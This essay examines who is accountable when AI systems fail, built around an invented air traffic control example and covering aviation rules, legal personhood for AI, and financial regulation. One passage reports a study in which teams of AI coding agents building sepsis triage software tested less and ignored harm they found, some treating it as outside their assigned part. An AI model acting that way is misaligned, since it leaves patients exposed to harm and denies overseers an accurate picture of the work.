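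Philosophers have since divided the problem into four separate gaps, which helps to explain why the two sides often talk past each other.

| Gap | What is missing | How it could arise in the air traffic example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who deserves blame | Everyone took proper care, and the software still missed the conflict |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their own part in what happened | The manager who approved the software has no idea how it works |
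| Public accountability | Officials who can explain a decision to the public | The regulator cannot say why it accepted the trial results |
| Active responsibility | People who know their duties and are able and willing to carry them out | Nobody at the centre knows who should watch for new faults |

Matthias was mainly concerned with the culpability gap, which good management cannot always close. The other gaps are more open to practical remedies. For example, List recommends a proposal by Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka for an "ethical black box", a device like an aircraft's flight recorder that stores what the system sensed and the state it was in. It would help managers and regulators explain a failure, though it would not make anyone culpable.

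Another reply is that someone can agree in advance to answer for the system. List proposes that regulators allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system is fit for moral responsibility or its legal representatives take on full responsibility for it. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a comment on List's paper, objects that such a transfer can fill a responsibility gap only where an independent reason to hold the group responsible already exists.

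The objection holds for blame, since nobody becomes guilty of a future software error by signing a form. But a person can sign up to a debt, or to a duty to investigate and put things right. Accountability in ICAO's sense is an obligation of this kind and does not depend on fault, so someone can be accountable even when nobody is to blame. This also partly answers Sparrow's worry about fairness, provided the accountable executive had the authority to withdraw the software.

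### If companies can be responsible, why not software?

People blame companies and courts fine them, even though a company has no body or feelings. Anyone who says that only human beings can be responsible has to explain this, so companies are the hardest comparison for people who doubt that AI can bear responsibility.

Philip Pettit's *Responsibility Incorporated* gives three conditions for holding an agent responsible. The agent must face a significant choice, be able to recognise the relative value of the options, and be able to choose in light of those values. Pettit argues that organisations such as businesses, universities and churches routinely meet all three. He adds that holding an organisation responsible is not redundant when some of its members are responsible too, because members may have excuses that the organisation lacks.

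Pettit discusses the Herald of Free Enterprise ferry disaster, a case List retells. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the ferry company, but the courts held nobody responsible to a degree that matched the almost two hundred deaths. Pettit and List think that treating the company itself as responsible might have closed this gap in responsibility.

A group can even make a decision that all its members oppose. Suppose three managers must decide whether to put the Digital Executive into service. The centre's rule is to vote on three questions and approve the software if a majority answers yes to each.

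| | Is the software accurate enough? | Is one controller per sector enough? | Does the backup work? | Would this manager approve it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager A | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Manager B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Manager C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The rule commits the centre to approval, although all three managers think the software is unsafe. Each can truthfully say that they voted against it on the point that worried them. The centre has no such excuse, because it had received all three warnings. The managers are not fully excused, since any of them could have objected to the result, and whoever wrote the rule may also deserve blame. Still, the example shows how a group's view can differ from the views of its members, which List and Pettit have studied formally. In *Group Responsibility*, List (2019) argues that the impossibility of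 reducing a group's responsibility to that of its members supports civil and even criminal liability for companies.

List's 2021 paper extends the argument to AI. He describes companies as a kind of artificial intelligence that runs on people instead of electronics. If an organisation can have goals, knowledge and a capacity for moral judgement, he sees no reason in principle why a machine could not have them too. He argues that a machine must meet these conditions itself to be responsible. The usefulness of closing a responsibility gap is not enough, since a hurricane may cause enormous damage for which no one is to blame and still not be responsible for it. Developers would have to build the machine to meet the conditions, either by programming moral rules into it or by training it on examples of moral decisions. List expects the rules to be easier to check and the training to come closer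 to human judgement.

This is a strong argument against the view that moral responsibility needs a human body or brain. Some philosophers avoid the conclusion by denying that companies are morally responsible. Others accept that companies are responsible but trace that responsibility back to their members. Porter and colleagues, for example, treat an institution's moral agency as ultimately that of the people in it, who act voluntarily, whereas an AI system has no such people.

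Unlike today's software, a company owns assets, so a court can make it pay. It also has a registered address and directors who must respond to a lawsuit or a regulator's questions. Lawmakers could give software substitutes for these, such as a bank account and an entry in a register.

A company's members help make it accountable, and their role would be hard to replace in an AI system. Shareholders can lose money and managers can lose their jobs when a company is fined, so people inside it have a reason to prevent harm. They can also feel ashamed of what the company did and argue for changing it. When an investigator questions a company, the people who answer may face consequences for lying. An AI agent has no career to lose, and even a fluent explanation of its behaviour may not match the process that caused it.

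List anticipates part of this. He considers the objection that a company can respond to moral criticism only because its members can, and replies that it matters only whether the organisation as a whole responds, not how. By the same reasoning, a machine might respond by different means. That seems right in principle, but somebody would have to build such a machine and show that it does respond. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability* argues that requiring "moral" AI in high-stakes settings would be too onerous, given the technical difficulties and the other ways to check a system's quality. For the Digital Executive, the requirement would also be a distraction, because the centre needs software that keeps aircraft apart and already has people who can answer for the software's failures.

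### The case for giving AI legal standing

The law could treat an AI system as a person for some purposes without deciding whether it deserves blame. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" responsible for making good any damage they caused. The idea remains controversial, and Idaho and Utah have since ruled out AI personhood by statute.

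Leibo and colleagues describe personhood as a bundle of rights and obligations that societies create to solve practical problems. A legislature can give an entity some of these and withhold others, so an AI agent could have a duty to pay for damage without having a right to vote. Leibo and colleagues make this argument without claiming that AI is conscious or rational.

The best example for those who argue that software can bear some responsibility comes from shipping. A ship can do great harm in a port while its owner is abroad or hidden behind a chain of companies. Maritime law therefore allows a claimant to sue the ship itself, without anyone having to believe that the ship did wrong. If nobody appears to defend it, the court can seize the ship and sell it to pay the claim.

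Leibo and colleagues imagine an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it then causes harm, the victims have no one to sue. Leibo and colleagues think that requiring every agent to have a human or corporate sponsor would not be enough, because sponsors die, disappear or hide, and a sponsor who can be found may argue that they neither controlled nor foresaw what the agent did.

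Leibo and colleagues draw partly on Roman law, which let a slave owner give a slave a separate fund, the *peculium*, to do business with. The owner was liable only up to the fund's value. They suggest a "digital peculium", under which an AI agent would need registered capital or insurance to cover the damage it might cause. They also cite Salib and Goldstein's argument that the law can deter an agent with property because it has something to lose. Registrars would issue each agent a lasting identity to stop it from escaping sanctions by copying itself. A court could then revoke the agent's registration, and with it the right to do business.

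### The objection that it would protect the people behind the system

Opponents of giving AI systems legal standing point out that companies and wealthy individuals would have a strong incentive to misuse it. They could assign their riskiest work to an AI system with little money, keep the profits, and leave victims to sue the system.

Something similar has happened with a legal person that was not a machine. A group of states set up the International Tin Council, which had legal personality and borrowed money to trade in tin. When the price collapsed, the council could not pay its debts, and the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, found no legal basis for making the member states pay. Courts can sometimes hold a company's owners liable, but they rarely do, and they might be even less certain how to treat a new kind of legal person.

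A cap on liability also weakens the incentive to prevent harm. Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI system has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing €100 million of damage, and that its owner could halve the risk by spending €20,000 a year. An owner liable for all the damage has an expected cost of €100,000 a year. The precaution saves €50,000, so it is worth buying. If the owner's liability is limited to a €5 million fund, the expected cost is only €5,000 and the precaution saves €2,500. A purely self-interested owner would not buy it, and if the accident happened, the victims would be uncompensated for €95 million of the damage.

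Lawmakers could meet this objection by requiring insurance for the full damage and letting insurers charge more for riskier systems. They could also keep the owner liable alongside the AI system, as List's proposal for strict liability would. But these changes weaken the case for giving the system legal standing at all. A car can be insured without being a legal person, and strict liability already applies to a sponsor who claims to have foreseen nothing. In the air traffic example, where the deployer is known and regulated, legal standing for the Digital Executive would give victims little they could not get from the centre, the developer and their insurers.

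The ownerless agent is a more serious problem, because there may be nobody to insure it or pay its debts. Opponents of making agents legal persons reply that a court could not punish an agent further after emptying its account. Leibo and colleagues could answer that losing its registration would still stop it from doing business. But their plan relies partly on the companies that provide the underlying language models to check each agent's credentials and refuse service to sanctioned agents. They observe that these companies are few and easy to identify, so lawmakers could directly require the companies to cut off ownerless agents, without making the agents legal persons. That would work less well for models that anyone can download and run, so seizing an agent's money or barring it from business might be worthwhile in those cases.

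### Is blame a fixed sum?

Suppose that a future version of the Digital Executive met all the conditions and deserved some of the blame for a collision. The natural conclusion that the people involved would then deserve less depends on there being a fixed amount of blame to divide.

One party's moral blame does not shrink because another party is also to blame. The manager who put the software into service knew that it had missed conflicts in trials. How much blame the manager deserves depends on what they knew, what choices they had and how far their decision contributed to the collision. None of these changes if the software could have known better too. Similarly, if two people separately give a patient a dose of the same drug, and either dose alone would have killed, neither can claim to be only half responsible.

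When two people each give half of a fatal dose, some philosophers think each is somewhat less responsible for the death because each only contributed to it. Others disagree. But any such reduction would be the same if the other half of the dose had come from a contaminated drip for which no one was to blame. If anything reduces a person's share of responsibility, it is that something else also contributed to the harm, whether or not that other cause deserves blame.

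The Digital Executive's failure is one of the causes of the loss of separation. If that partly excuses the planner or the managers, it does so even if the software is only a faulty machine, and they would be no more excused if philosophers decided it was a moral agent. People may well blame a manager less when a machine is involved, even if that is a mistake, but experiments are needed to find out whether they do.

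Compensation is different because it is normally limited to the victims' loss. If a collision costs the victims €10 million and a fund attached to the software pays €3 million, the centre, the developer and their insurers owe the remaining €7 million. Giving software a legal share of responsibility can therefore reduce what people and companies owe, so the objection that it shields them is stronger than any worry about diluting blame. The fund's payment would not reduce the accountable executive's duty to explain the collision.

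## Naming who is accountable before anything goes wrong

A duty to explain a collision does little good if every manager thinks it belongs to someone else. ICAO's framework therefore requires organisations to state in their safety policy who holds that duty, before anything goes wrong and while nobody has a reason to avoid it. Organisations then tell their staff who it is as part of safety promotion.

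### What an organisation has to write down

Element 1.2 of ICAO's framework contains five requirements. First, the organisation must identify its accountable executive, who answers for the safety management system "irrespective of other functions", so a chief executive who also controls the budget can't argue that the budget came first. Second, the organisation must define its lines of accountability. At the control centre, one line might run from the shift supervisor through the head of operations to the chief executive.

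The organisation must also identify every manager's and employee's safety responsibilities, then document and communicate them along with each person's authority. If the written record lists only coordination as the Human Planner's responsibility, an investigator can see from it that checking the Digital Executive was not the planner's job.

Lastly, the organisation must define which levels of management may decide whether a safety risk is tolerable. AI makes this harder because someone can make such a decision just by changing a technical setting. Suppose an engineer can make the Digital Executive more cautious, so that it misses fewer conflicts but sends more aircraft on needless detours. Whoever picks the setting decides how many missed conflicts the centre will accept. Unless the policy reserves that choice for a manager, an engineer may make it without anyone noticing that it was a decision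 about risk.

ICAO also requires the accountable executive to sign the safety policy, which must include a clear statement about providing the resources to carry it out. The safety manager may take on other duties only if they create no conflict of interest, so the manager who persuaded the board to buy the Digital Executive would be a poor choice for the job.

English healthcare has no equivalent of the whole arrangement. HSSIB's *Safety management systems*, a report by England's healthcare safety investigator, found clear accountability for safety within each hospital or other provider, but no framework specifying who should be accountable for risks across levels of the health system. A hospital can name an executive accountable for its own wards, but it is harder to name anyone accountable for a fault in software that fifty hospitals bought on the advice of a national body.

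### The problem of many hands, and three other barriers

The political scientist Dennis Thompson described this difficulty in 1980 as the problem of many hands. When many people and groups contribute to an outcome, it is hard even in principle to determine who is responsible for it. As Ryan and colleagues report, Thompson later used the banking crisis of 2007 and the Gulf of Mexico oil spill of 2010 as examples, and noted that some people unfairly escape blame while others unfairly receive it. He proposed adding oversight bodies and giving conflicting responsibilities to different bodies. But each overseer is another party who could be responsible, so adding overseers helps only if somebody has defined what they answer for.

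In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum describes four barriers to accountability in computing. The first is the problem of many hands. The others are accepting bugs as inevitable, using the computer as a scapegoat, and owning software without being liable for it. All four could arise after the two aircraft lose separation.

The problem of many hands is the easiest to see. The developer's engineers can point out that the centre tested the software on local traffic. The centre's managers can reply that the regulator approved it, and the regulator can reply that it relied on the centre's safety assessment. Each statement may be true. ICAO addresses part of this problem with a note that nothing in the annex is intended to transfer an organisation's responsibilities to the state. It also requires organisations to look for hazards at their interfaces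 with others, where a task is most likely to have no owner.

The second barrier is that a developer can move from the fair observation that all complex software contains errors to the claim that nobody is accountable for any particular error. Machine learning makes this easier, because the developer can describe a missed conflict as part of the system's expected error rate. Ryan and colleagues accept that bugs will remain in safety-critical systems, but they expect developers to reduce them systematically and provide evidence of having done so. The centre and the regulator also accepted the error rate when they let the system into service. If a named manager judged that rate tolerable, people can ask that manager about it.

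A planner who had no way to intervene can honestly blame the computer, but that explanation is weaker from the manager who chose it. Including the Digital Executive's work in the line of accountability removes most of the manager's excuse, because blaming the software then only identifies which manager has to explain.

Ownership without liability mainly affects the relationship between developer and deployer. A developer can keep its code and training data secret and use the contract to disclaim liability for what the software does. The centre then has to answer for a system it is not allowed to inspect. It can bargain for test results, notice of changes and access to logs, but only before it signs.

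Naming an accountable executive works better when responsibility is spread among many people in one organisation than when it is spread across several organisations. European air traffic rules partly fill this gap. According to a 2024 EASA concept paper on machine learning, air traffic organisations manage a change to equipment, procedures and staff as a single change, which the regulator then approves. EU rules adopted in 2023 also provide for the approval of organisations that design or produce air traffic equipment. A developer covered by these rules has its own obligations to a regulator, as well as any contractual obligations to the air traffic centre.

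### How the assignment shifts as the AI does more

The same concept paper grades AI systems by how they share authority with the end user, the person working directly with them. EASA defines authority as the ability to make decisions without needing the other's approval. The table's last column is an inference from EASA's definitions, which don't allocate accountability.

| EASA level | What the AI does | End user's authority | What the end user can fairly answer for |
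|---|---|---|---|
| 1A and 1B | Supplies information or suggests options | Full | The decision, given the information shown |
| 2A | Acts automatically, but the user can check every decision and stop every action | Full | The decision, if the checking is realistic |
| 2B | Takes some decisions itself and exchanges tasks with the user | Partial | The tasks the user held at the time |
| 3A | Decides and acts, with a user who can override it when alerted | Limited | The response to an alert |
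| 3B | Decides and acts with no user involved | None | Nothing during the operation |

The organisation's accountability is the same in every row, but as the frontline operator's part shrinks, the organisation has to answer for more of the outcome by itself, and the people who can influence that outcome do so earlier. A controller who receives advice can reject it on the spot, whereas at level 3B somebody may have made the last human decision about a conflict two years earlier, during testing. Guillaume Soudain, an EASA software expert, said of an early version of the levels in Aviation Week's *Certifying Artificial Intelligence Is Key To Automating Air Mobility* that full oversight of the design phase is mandatory at every level.

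In EASA's example of Level 2B, the AI manages an aircraft's speed while the pilot manages its attitude. Either can have a given task, but not both at once, and they can exchange tasks during the flight. After an accident, investigators would need a record of every exchange to know who had which task. Without one, the pilot could sincerely believe the AI had a task while the airline sincerely believed the pilot had it.

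The Digital Executive probably belongs at level 3, because EASA makes it a strong condition of level 2 that the end user can intervene in every decision or action, and nothing in the scenario gives the planner that ability. Until this year, EASA's guidance did not cover level 3 systems. In June, EASA (2026) published a draft that extends the guidance to them, including operations in which the human end user is remote or absent. The consultation closed on 12 August.

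*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (mefby, 2026), a summary of the draft on a personal website, describes two forms of oversight for these operations. In one, a person intervenes from a distance when the system raises an alert. In the other, "delegated oversight", an independent technical system does the monitoring a person would have done. This would delegate responsibility in ICAO's sense, since monitoring is a function. Someone would still have to answer for the choice of that system, and for whether it was independent enough to detect what the first system missed.

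EASA has not settled who that should be. In a paper for a September conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggested that regulators ask who remains responsible for a decision under advanced automation, and whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. It also said that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. These are good questions, but each organisation has to answer them itself.

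Pilots' representatives object to sharing decisions with AI and would prefer that the higher levels did not arise. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that the European Cockpit Association warns against rules that could be read as granting AI operational authority while the technology is in its present state. Keeping humans as the sole decision-makers would keep accountability simple if they really made the decisions. A pilot who approves every action but has no time to examine any of them would have full authority in name only.

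### Mapping responsibilities in advance

Ryan and colleagues propose a method for finding tasks that are easy to miss when assigning responsibility. A team of specialists lists the people, institutions and AI systems involved, the tasks each performs, and the resources they produce or use, such as a dataset or a prediction. The team draws these as a diagram, with lines showing who is responsible for what, in which sense, and who depends on whom. They then go through the diagram with a set of guidewords and ask what would happen if each task were missing, late, insufficient, duplicated, or given to the wrong actor or someone already overloaded.

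One of their examples is a system they were developing for patients with type 2 diabetes. It uses recent test results to predict whether a patient has a high or low risk of a complication, such as a heart attack, within six months. During a consultation, the clinician sees the prediction and the factors that influenced it most, and may disregard the prediction.

The training data came from a database that staff at many clinics had maintained for many years. Ryan and colleagues applied "insufficient" to the task of maintaining it, and reasoned that missing records for some kinds of patient could make predictions poor for similar patients and lead a clinician to the wrong treatment. They gave the developer the job of checking the data and compensating for gaps where possible. They also found that somebody needed to check the software tools used to build the system. There was no settled guidance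 yet on good practice for AI in medical devices, although the US Food and Drug Administration was drafting some.

Ryan and colleagues' most telling conclusion was that the system might increase the clinician's burden of risk instead of reducing it. Several of the proposed remedies relied on the clinician to discuss the prediction with the patient, study the explanation, and give priority to clinical expertise. Each is sensible on its own, but together they could overload the clinician and lengthen the appointment. The explanation might not help much either, because the same factors can have similar influence on a high-risk and a low-risk prediction. A team that considered each hazard separately could easily miss the combined burden, since "the clinician will check" looks like a solution to each one.

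The evidence for the method is still thin. Ryan and colleagues relied mainly on expert and peer review, and they have not shown that teams using it have fewer accidents. The method also depends on the specialists thinking of the right failures. But it costs little compared with a trial of new software, and it produces something an accountable executive can read and question.

### Testing the assignments at the control centre

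A simplified version for the air traffic example might look like this. The names and times are invented, and the last column describes the accountable person's position, whether a person or an AI system performs the task.

| Decision | Who performs it | Who is accountable | Authority, information and time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the Digital Executive into service with a known miss rate | Project managers | Accountable executive | Can refuse; has the trial results; months |
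| Approve the change | Regulator's inspectors | Regulator's director | Can refuse or ask for more trials; has the centre's safety assessment; months |
| Install a software update | The centre's engineers | Head of engineering | Can postpone or reverse it; has local test results; days |
| Separate two converging aircraft | Digital Executive | Head of operations | Can withdraw the system beforehand; has monthly performance reports; no time during the event |
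| Accept an aircraft into the sector | Human Planner | Human Planner | Can refuse; has a traffic display; several minutes |
| Take over after an alert | Human Planner | Human Planner, if the assignment is fair | May lack an override; may not know what the software has told the pilots; about a minute |

The idea of meaningful human control offers a way to judge whether these assignments are fair. It comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where campaigners argued that a person who presses a button without knowing what will follow does not really control the weapon. In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set two conditions for such control. The system must respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. Its actions must also be traceable to at least one person who understands both what the system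 can do and their own moral responsibility for its effects. For an individual assignment, the test is whether the person has enough authority, information and time.

The planner's duty to take over is the most doubtful entry. Suppose two aircraft are flying towards each other at 450 knots each, so they are closing at 900 knots, or 15 nautical miles a minute. If they must stay 5 miles apart and the alert sounds when they are 20 miles apart, the planner has one minute. If it takes 15 seconds to find the two aircraft on the display, 15 to choose a turn, 10 to instruct a pilot and 30 for the turn to take effect, the total is 70 seconds, and even a planner who does everything right will be too late. An alert at 35 miles would give the planner two minutes. The centre can make the assignment fairer by changing the design, and it should not write the planner's name in that row until it does.

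Nobody at the centre has control when the Digital Executive separates two aircraft. Holding the head of operations accountable can still be fair, because they controlled the system's use beforehand and continue to do so from month to month. But they must be able to withdraw the system in practice. If the centre has let so many controllers go that it cannot handle the traffic without the software, the head of operations can withdraw it only by closing much of the airspace. It would then be better to name the accountable executive in that row, because they approved the staffing. Alternatively, the centre could keep enough controllers to run a reduced service without the software.

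The centre applies this test before any accident, so it does not reward an executive for never asking for the trial results. A failed test means that the centre must give somebody the missing information or keep the software out of service. If the test decided blame after an accident, it would reward ignorance, because an executive with less information has less control and so a better claim that the assignment was unfair. But an executive who could have asked for the results and chose not to still had more control than one from whom others concealed them.

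### Britain's Senior Managers regime

British finance goes further than aviation in attaching personal penalties to named roles. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, firms must have identifiable people in charge of particular parts of the business. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) can take action against a senior manager when misconduct occurs in that manager's area. The law firm Doyle Clayton explains that the FCA must prove the manager did not take reasonable steps, judged by what a reasonable manager with the same role, responsibilities and knowledge would have done. The penalties include large fines and bans.

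Accountability as ICAO defines it does not depend on fault, but the British regulator can punish a senior manager only for falling short of a standard. The British rule is therefore closer to blame. It gives managers a stronger personal reason to supervise AI, but also a reason to collect paperwork showing that they did.

The FCA does not plan to write special rules for AI. *AI, Accountability and SM&CR for Finance Leaders*, a guide by the consultancy FD Capital, describes it as settled that AI will have no dedicated senior manager function, so accountability stays with whoever runs the business area that uses the system. This seems right. A single head of AI would be easy to identify after a failure, but might know little about mortgages or insurance claims, and the managers who did know could come to see the AI as someone else's responsibility.

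Dividing the work can still help, because the person who benefits from an AI system's speed is then not the only one checking its errors. The Australian Government's *Accountability* guidance asks public bodies to name who is responsible for using a system's outputs, for monitoring its performance and for governing its data, preferably not the same person for all three. An organisation can divide the work this way and still have one person accountable for the whole, as long as everyone named reports to the manager who holds that role.

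British managers know they are accountable but have had less guidance on what this requires of them. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the financial authorities' "wait-and-see" approach to AI. The committee asked the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of the year, including on the level of assurance it expects from senior managers, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. Another law firm, Addleshaw Goddard, reports that the FCA has committed to describing good and poor practice. In a speech quoted by the software company Aveni, Sheldon Mills, who leads an FCA review of AI in retail finance, asked what reasonable steps look like when a model updates weekly.

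HCR Law's *FCA's AI regulation of industry impacts* (2026) reports that some in the industry consider it unduly burdensome to hold managers accountable for AI systems they do not fully understand, while the FCA thinks it reasonable to expect understanding from a senior manager. The disagreement depends on what a manager has to understand. Few executives could explain why a neural network gave a particular answer, just as few airline executives could explain the metallurgy of a turbine blade. But a manager can know what the system is for, how often it fails and for whom, and who will notice when it gets worse. If the system is updated weekly, a manager could require that every update pass a fixed set of tests before it goes live, and that staff be able to restore the previous version within an hour. If nobody in the firm can provide this information and these safeguards, the reasonable step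 is to keep the system out of use.

### Naming a safety lead among AI agents

Organisations have begun to deploy teams of AI agents that divide a job among themselves, and the problem of many hands arises in these teams too. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams running on the same model. In one task the agents had to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient or less. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. The 100 test patients included 28 with sepsis. To catch 95% of them, the software would have to treat at least 27 people, which would bring the average cost to at least $1,445. The agents therefore had to choose which goal to sacrifice.

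Each team had eight coding agents and a manager agent that divided the work into eight parts. On Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams than for a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. Agents in teams tested the complete program less often and discovered harm less often. When they discovered it, they were less likely to try to fix it, and some treated it as outside their assigned part.

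Srinivasan and colleagues then tried several ways of assigning responsibility for safety. Telling all eight coding agents that they were personally responsible for the whole system's safety did not reliably close the gap, and neither did requiring them to report concerns to the manager agent. Having the manager agent name one coding agent as safety lead worked better. The safety lead was responsible for making the complete system safe and could change any file. Averaged across the models, this raised the share of sepsis cases caught by 26 percentage points over an ordinary team. A single agent did 24 points better than the ordinary team.

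The safety lead had an uneven effect on two of the five models. The most reliable arrangement combined it with a safety document that the manager agent wrote before dividing up the work. Even with that arrangement, one model scored 8 points lower than a single agent on a second task, which was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation. All the models were versions of Anthropic's Claude, and one of the five, Sonnet 4.6, also judged from the transcripts whether agents had tested for harm or ignored it. The results are a reason to try a safety lead in other AI teams, but they are weak evidence about human teams.

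They do fit the pattern of ICAO's fifth requirement, in which a duty comes with the authority to decide. The successful safety lead could repair any part of the program, whereas an agent that could only report a concern depended on another to act. In the terms used here, though, the researchers gave the lead a responsibility and the authority to carry it out, but did not make it accountable, because its part ended with the run and it had nothing to lose if the software later missed a patient. It also held the position only because people had instructed the manager agent to fill it.

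A control centre could sensibly use such an agent to examine updates to the Digital Executive. The centre's table would list the agent as performing the task and the head of engineering as still accountable for it. The head of engineering would have to decide what the agent may change, test whether it finds faults that engineers have planted, and explain to the regulator why the centre relied on it.

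## What training and safety communication can do

Once the control centre has decided who is accountable for each decision, it has to tell its staff and train them to do their part. Ziakkas and colleagues advise organisations to emphasise shared responsibility, assuming that what people hear about responsibility changes how they treat an AI system. Psychologists have tested parts of that assumption since the 1990s, with mixed results.

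### What staff need to know

ICAO divides safety promotion into training and communication. The organisation must run a training programme that makes staff competent to perform their duties in the safety management system, and the scope of the training must suit each person's involvement in the system. It must also have a formal means of communication that makes staff aware of the system, conveys safety-critical information, and explains why the organisation takes particular safety actions and introduces or changes procedures.

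All of this applies to AI, even though AI isn't mentioned. Training must suit each person's involvement, so the accountable executive who accepts the Digital Executive's miss rate needs a course as much as the Human Planner does. The accountable executive has to know how many missed conflicts a rate of 1 in 100 would mean in a year of traffic. The planner has to know which kinds of conflict the software tends to miss and what the display looks like when it misses one. The duty to explain changes matters too, because a planner who hears only that there is a new rule about crossing traffic may stop following it after a month. A planner who hears that the software missed three such conflicts in trials has a reason to keep looking for them.

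The course for a frontline operator has to cover at least the system's limits, who makes which decisions, when to override the software and how to report odd behaviour. Overriding is probably the hardest to teach. An override can itself cause an accident, so it isn't enough to tell operators to override whenever they are in doubt. For example, a planner who cancels a turn that the software has already given to a pilot may put two aircraft back on converging paths. The rule has to specify what the planner must check first, and what to do when there is no time to check.

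Reporting is easy to neglect. If the Digital Executive turns an aircraft left and then right for no visible reason, and nothing comes of it, the planner may assume that the engineers already know. Ziakkas and colleagues want organisations to encourage reports of such behaviour. Staff will report it only if they trust that nobody will use the report against them, which depends on the organisation's just culture. Participants in the Flight Safety Foundation forum added another subject, the fallback procedures staff need when an AI tool is unavailable, degraded or producing conflicting results.

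### Conflicting advice, FAIR³ and override rates

Ziakkas and colleagues recommend exercises in which the AI gives ambiguous or conflicting advice. They want these exercises to fit two existing aviation training methods. Competency-based training and assessment judges trainees by whether they show defined skills, and evidence-based training uses operational data to choose what crews practise. For example, the software might recommend a turn into a storm shown on another screen. The trainee would have to decide which source to check, how long to spend on it and what to do if the conflict remains. An instructor would record how the trainee reached the decision as well as whether it was right, since a trainee can reject bad advice by luck.

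The exercises also need cases where the AI is right. If half of the advice in the simulator is wrong, but only 1 recommendation in 100 is wrong at work, trainees may learn to reject good advice. They may also conclude that the software fails mainly in the simulator, and relax once they are back in the control room.

The paper's five-element FAIR³ framework gives training a structure. The table pairs each element with a question that a course at the centre could answer. The questions are illustrative and do not come from the paper.

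| Element | What the organisation has to settle | Question for a course at the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Which tasks the AI performs, and within what limits | Does the software handle emergencies, or only normal traffic? |
| Authority | Who may decide, so that decisions do not drift to the AI | May the planner cancel a turn that the software has ordered? |
| Information | Whether the AI gives people what they need to judge its output | Does the display show an aircraft's new route at once? |
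| Responsibility | Which person has which duty | Who watches for new faults after an update? |
| Resilience | How people recover when the AI behaves unexpectedly | How does a controller take over a busy sector by hand? |

Most of these questions follow from the centre's existing duties under ICAO's framework. Resilience probably adds the most to those duties, because the centre has to plan for failures nobody has predicted. Controllers who have not separated traffic by hand for two years may be unable to take over, even if they know exactly who has to.

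Ziakkas and colleagues also propose indicators that could help detect trouble before an accident, including trends in how often people override the AI and how often human and AI decisions conflict. An override rate is easy to collect but hard to interpret. In an invented example, controllers receive 1,000 recommendations a month from an advisory system, and the override rate halves between January and June.

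| | Wrong recommendations | Overrides of wrong advice | Overrides of good advice | Override rate | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 20 | 18 | 12 | 3% | 2 |
| June, if the software has improved | 10 | 9 | 6 | 1.5% | 1 |
| June, if controllers check less | 20 | 9 | 6 | 1.5% | 11 |

The override rate is the same in both versions of June, although controllers follow eleven times as much wrong advice in one as in the other. To tell the two apart, the centre would have to examine a sample of accepted recommendations. It should also avoid setting a target for overrides, because staff could meet it by rejecting harmless advice. The override rate would be useless as an indicator for the Digital Executive, because the scenario gives the planner no way to override it and the rate would always be zero.

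The paper reports no trials of the exercises, FAIR³ or the indicators, so the case for them rests on their plausibility and on other researchers' findings about similar measures.

### Tool or teammate?

The phrase "shared responsibility between humans and AI systems" describes the software as a kind of colleague. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) considers this wording a hazard. Its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* adopts the principle that people should treat AI "as an algorithm or computer, not as a human".

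The FAA gives two reasons not to describe AI as a colleague. The first is that the description suggests the software itself has taken on responsibility. The agency argues that when automation takes over a person's task, responsibility moves from the operator to the system's designer, who has to spell out what remains for people to do. The second is that the description can lead pilots to mispredict the software, which fails in different ways from people. A pilot who thinks of it as another person may expect to be able to reason or negotiate with it.

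The FAA is strict about the words used to describe AI. AI may have some control over flight functions, but it "is not accountable for anything". It can therefore perform autopilot functions, but it cannot be a copilot or part of crew resource management, the practice of using everyone in a crew to catch errors and share the work. The agency also avoids speaking of trust in AI. Avinash Pinto of the MITRE Corporation, quoted in Halldale's *Sorry, Siri. Apologies, Alexa. You Cannot Be a Virtual Co-Pilot*, objects to human names for virtual assistants on the same grounds. By this standard, "Digital Executive" is also a poor name for air traffic software.

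The FAA also differs from Ziakkas and colleagues (2026) on who is responsible for AI. Ziakkas and colleagues name the organisation and its personnel, whereas the FAA names the designer and maintainer, unless the law assigns responsibility elsewhere. The FAA is writing mainly about approving aircraft systems, where the question is whether a product meets its requirements. Developer and deployer can both be accountable, but a training slide that gave only Ziakkas and colleagues' view would leave out the developer.

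EASA, the European aviation regulator, also takes a human-centred approach to AI, but uses the warmer term "human-AI teaming". *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025) quotes EASA's definitions of two kinds of teaming. In cooperation, the AI helps users reach their own goals, with tasks allocated in advance. In collaboration, the user and the AI work towards a shared goal and can reallocate tasks in real time, which requires them to communicate and share an awareness of the situation. No civil aviation system is yet collaborative in this sense.

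These definitions serve engineers better than the FAA's vocabulary does. An engineer building software that exchanges tasks with a pilot needs to know that the software must announce each exchange, and "collaboration" is a short name for that requirement. But a pilot who hears that the AI shares awareness of the situation may suppose that it has noticed smoke, a nervous first officer and everything else a human colleague would notice. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* itself warns that language models can feel like people to their users although they understand nothing.

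Participants in the Flight Safety Foundation forum sided with the FAA. They warned that giving an AI model "teammate" status leads people to credit it with abilities it lacks and to predict its behaviour wrongly. They added that people may also overlook what the model does well because they misunderstand its limits.

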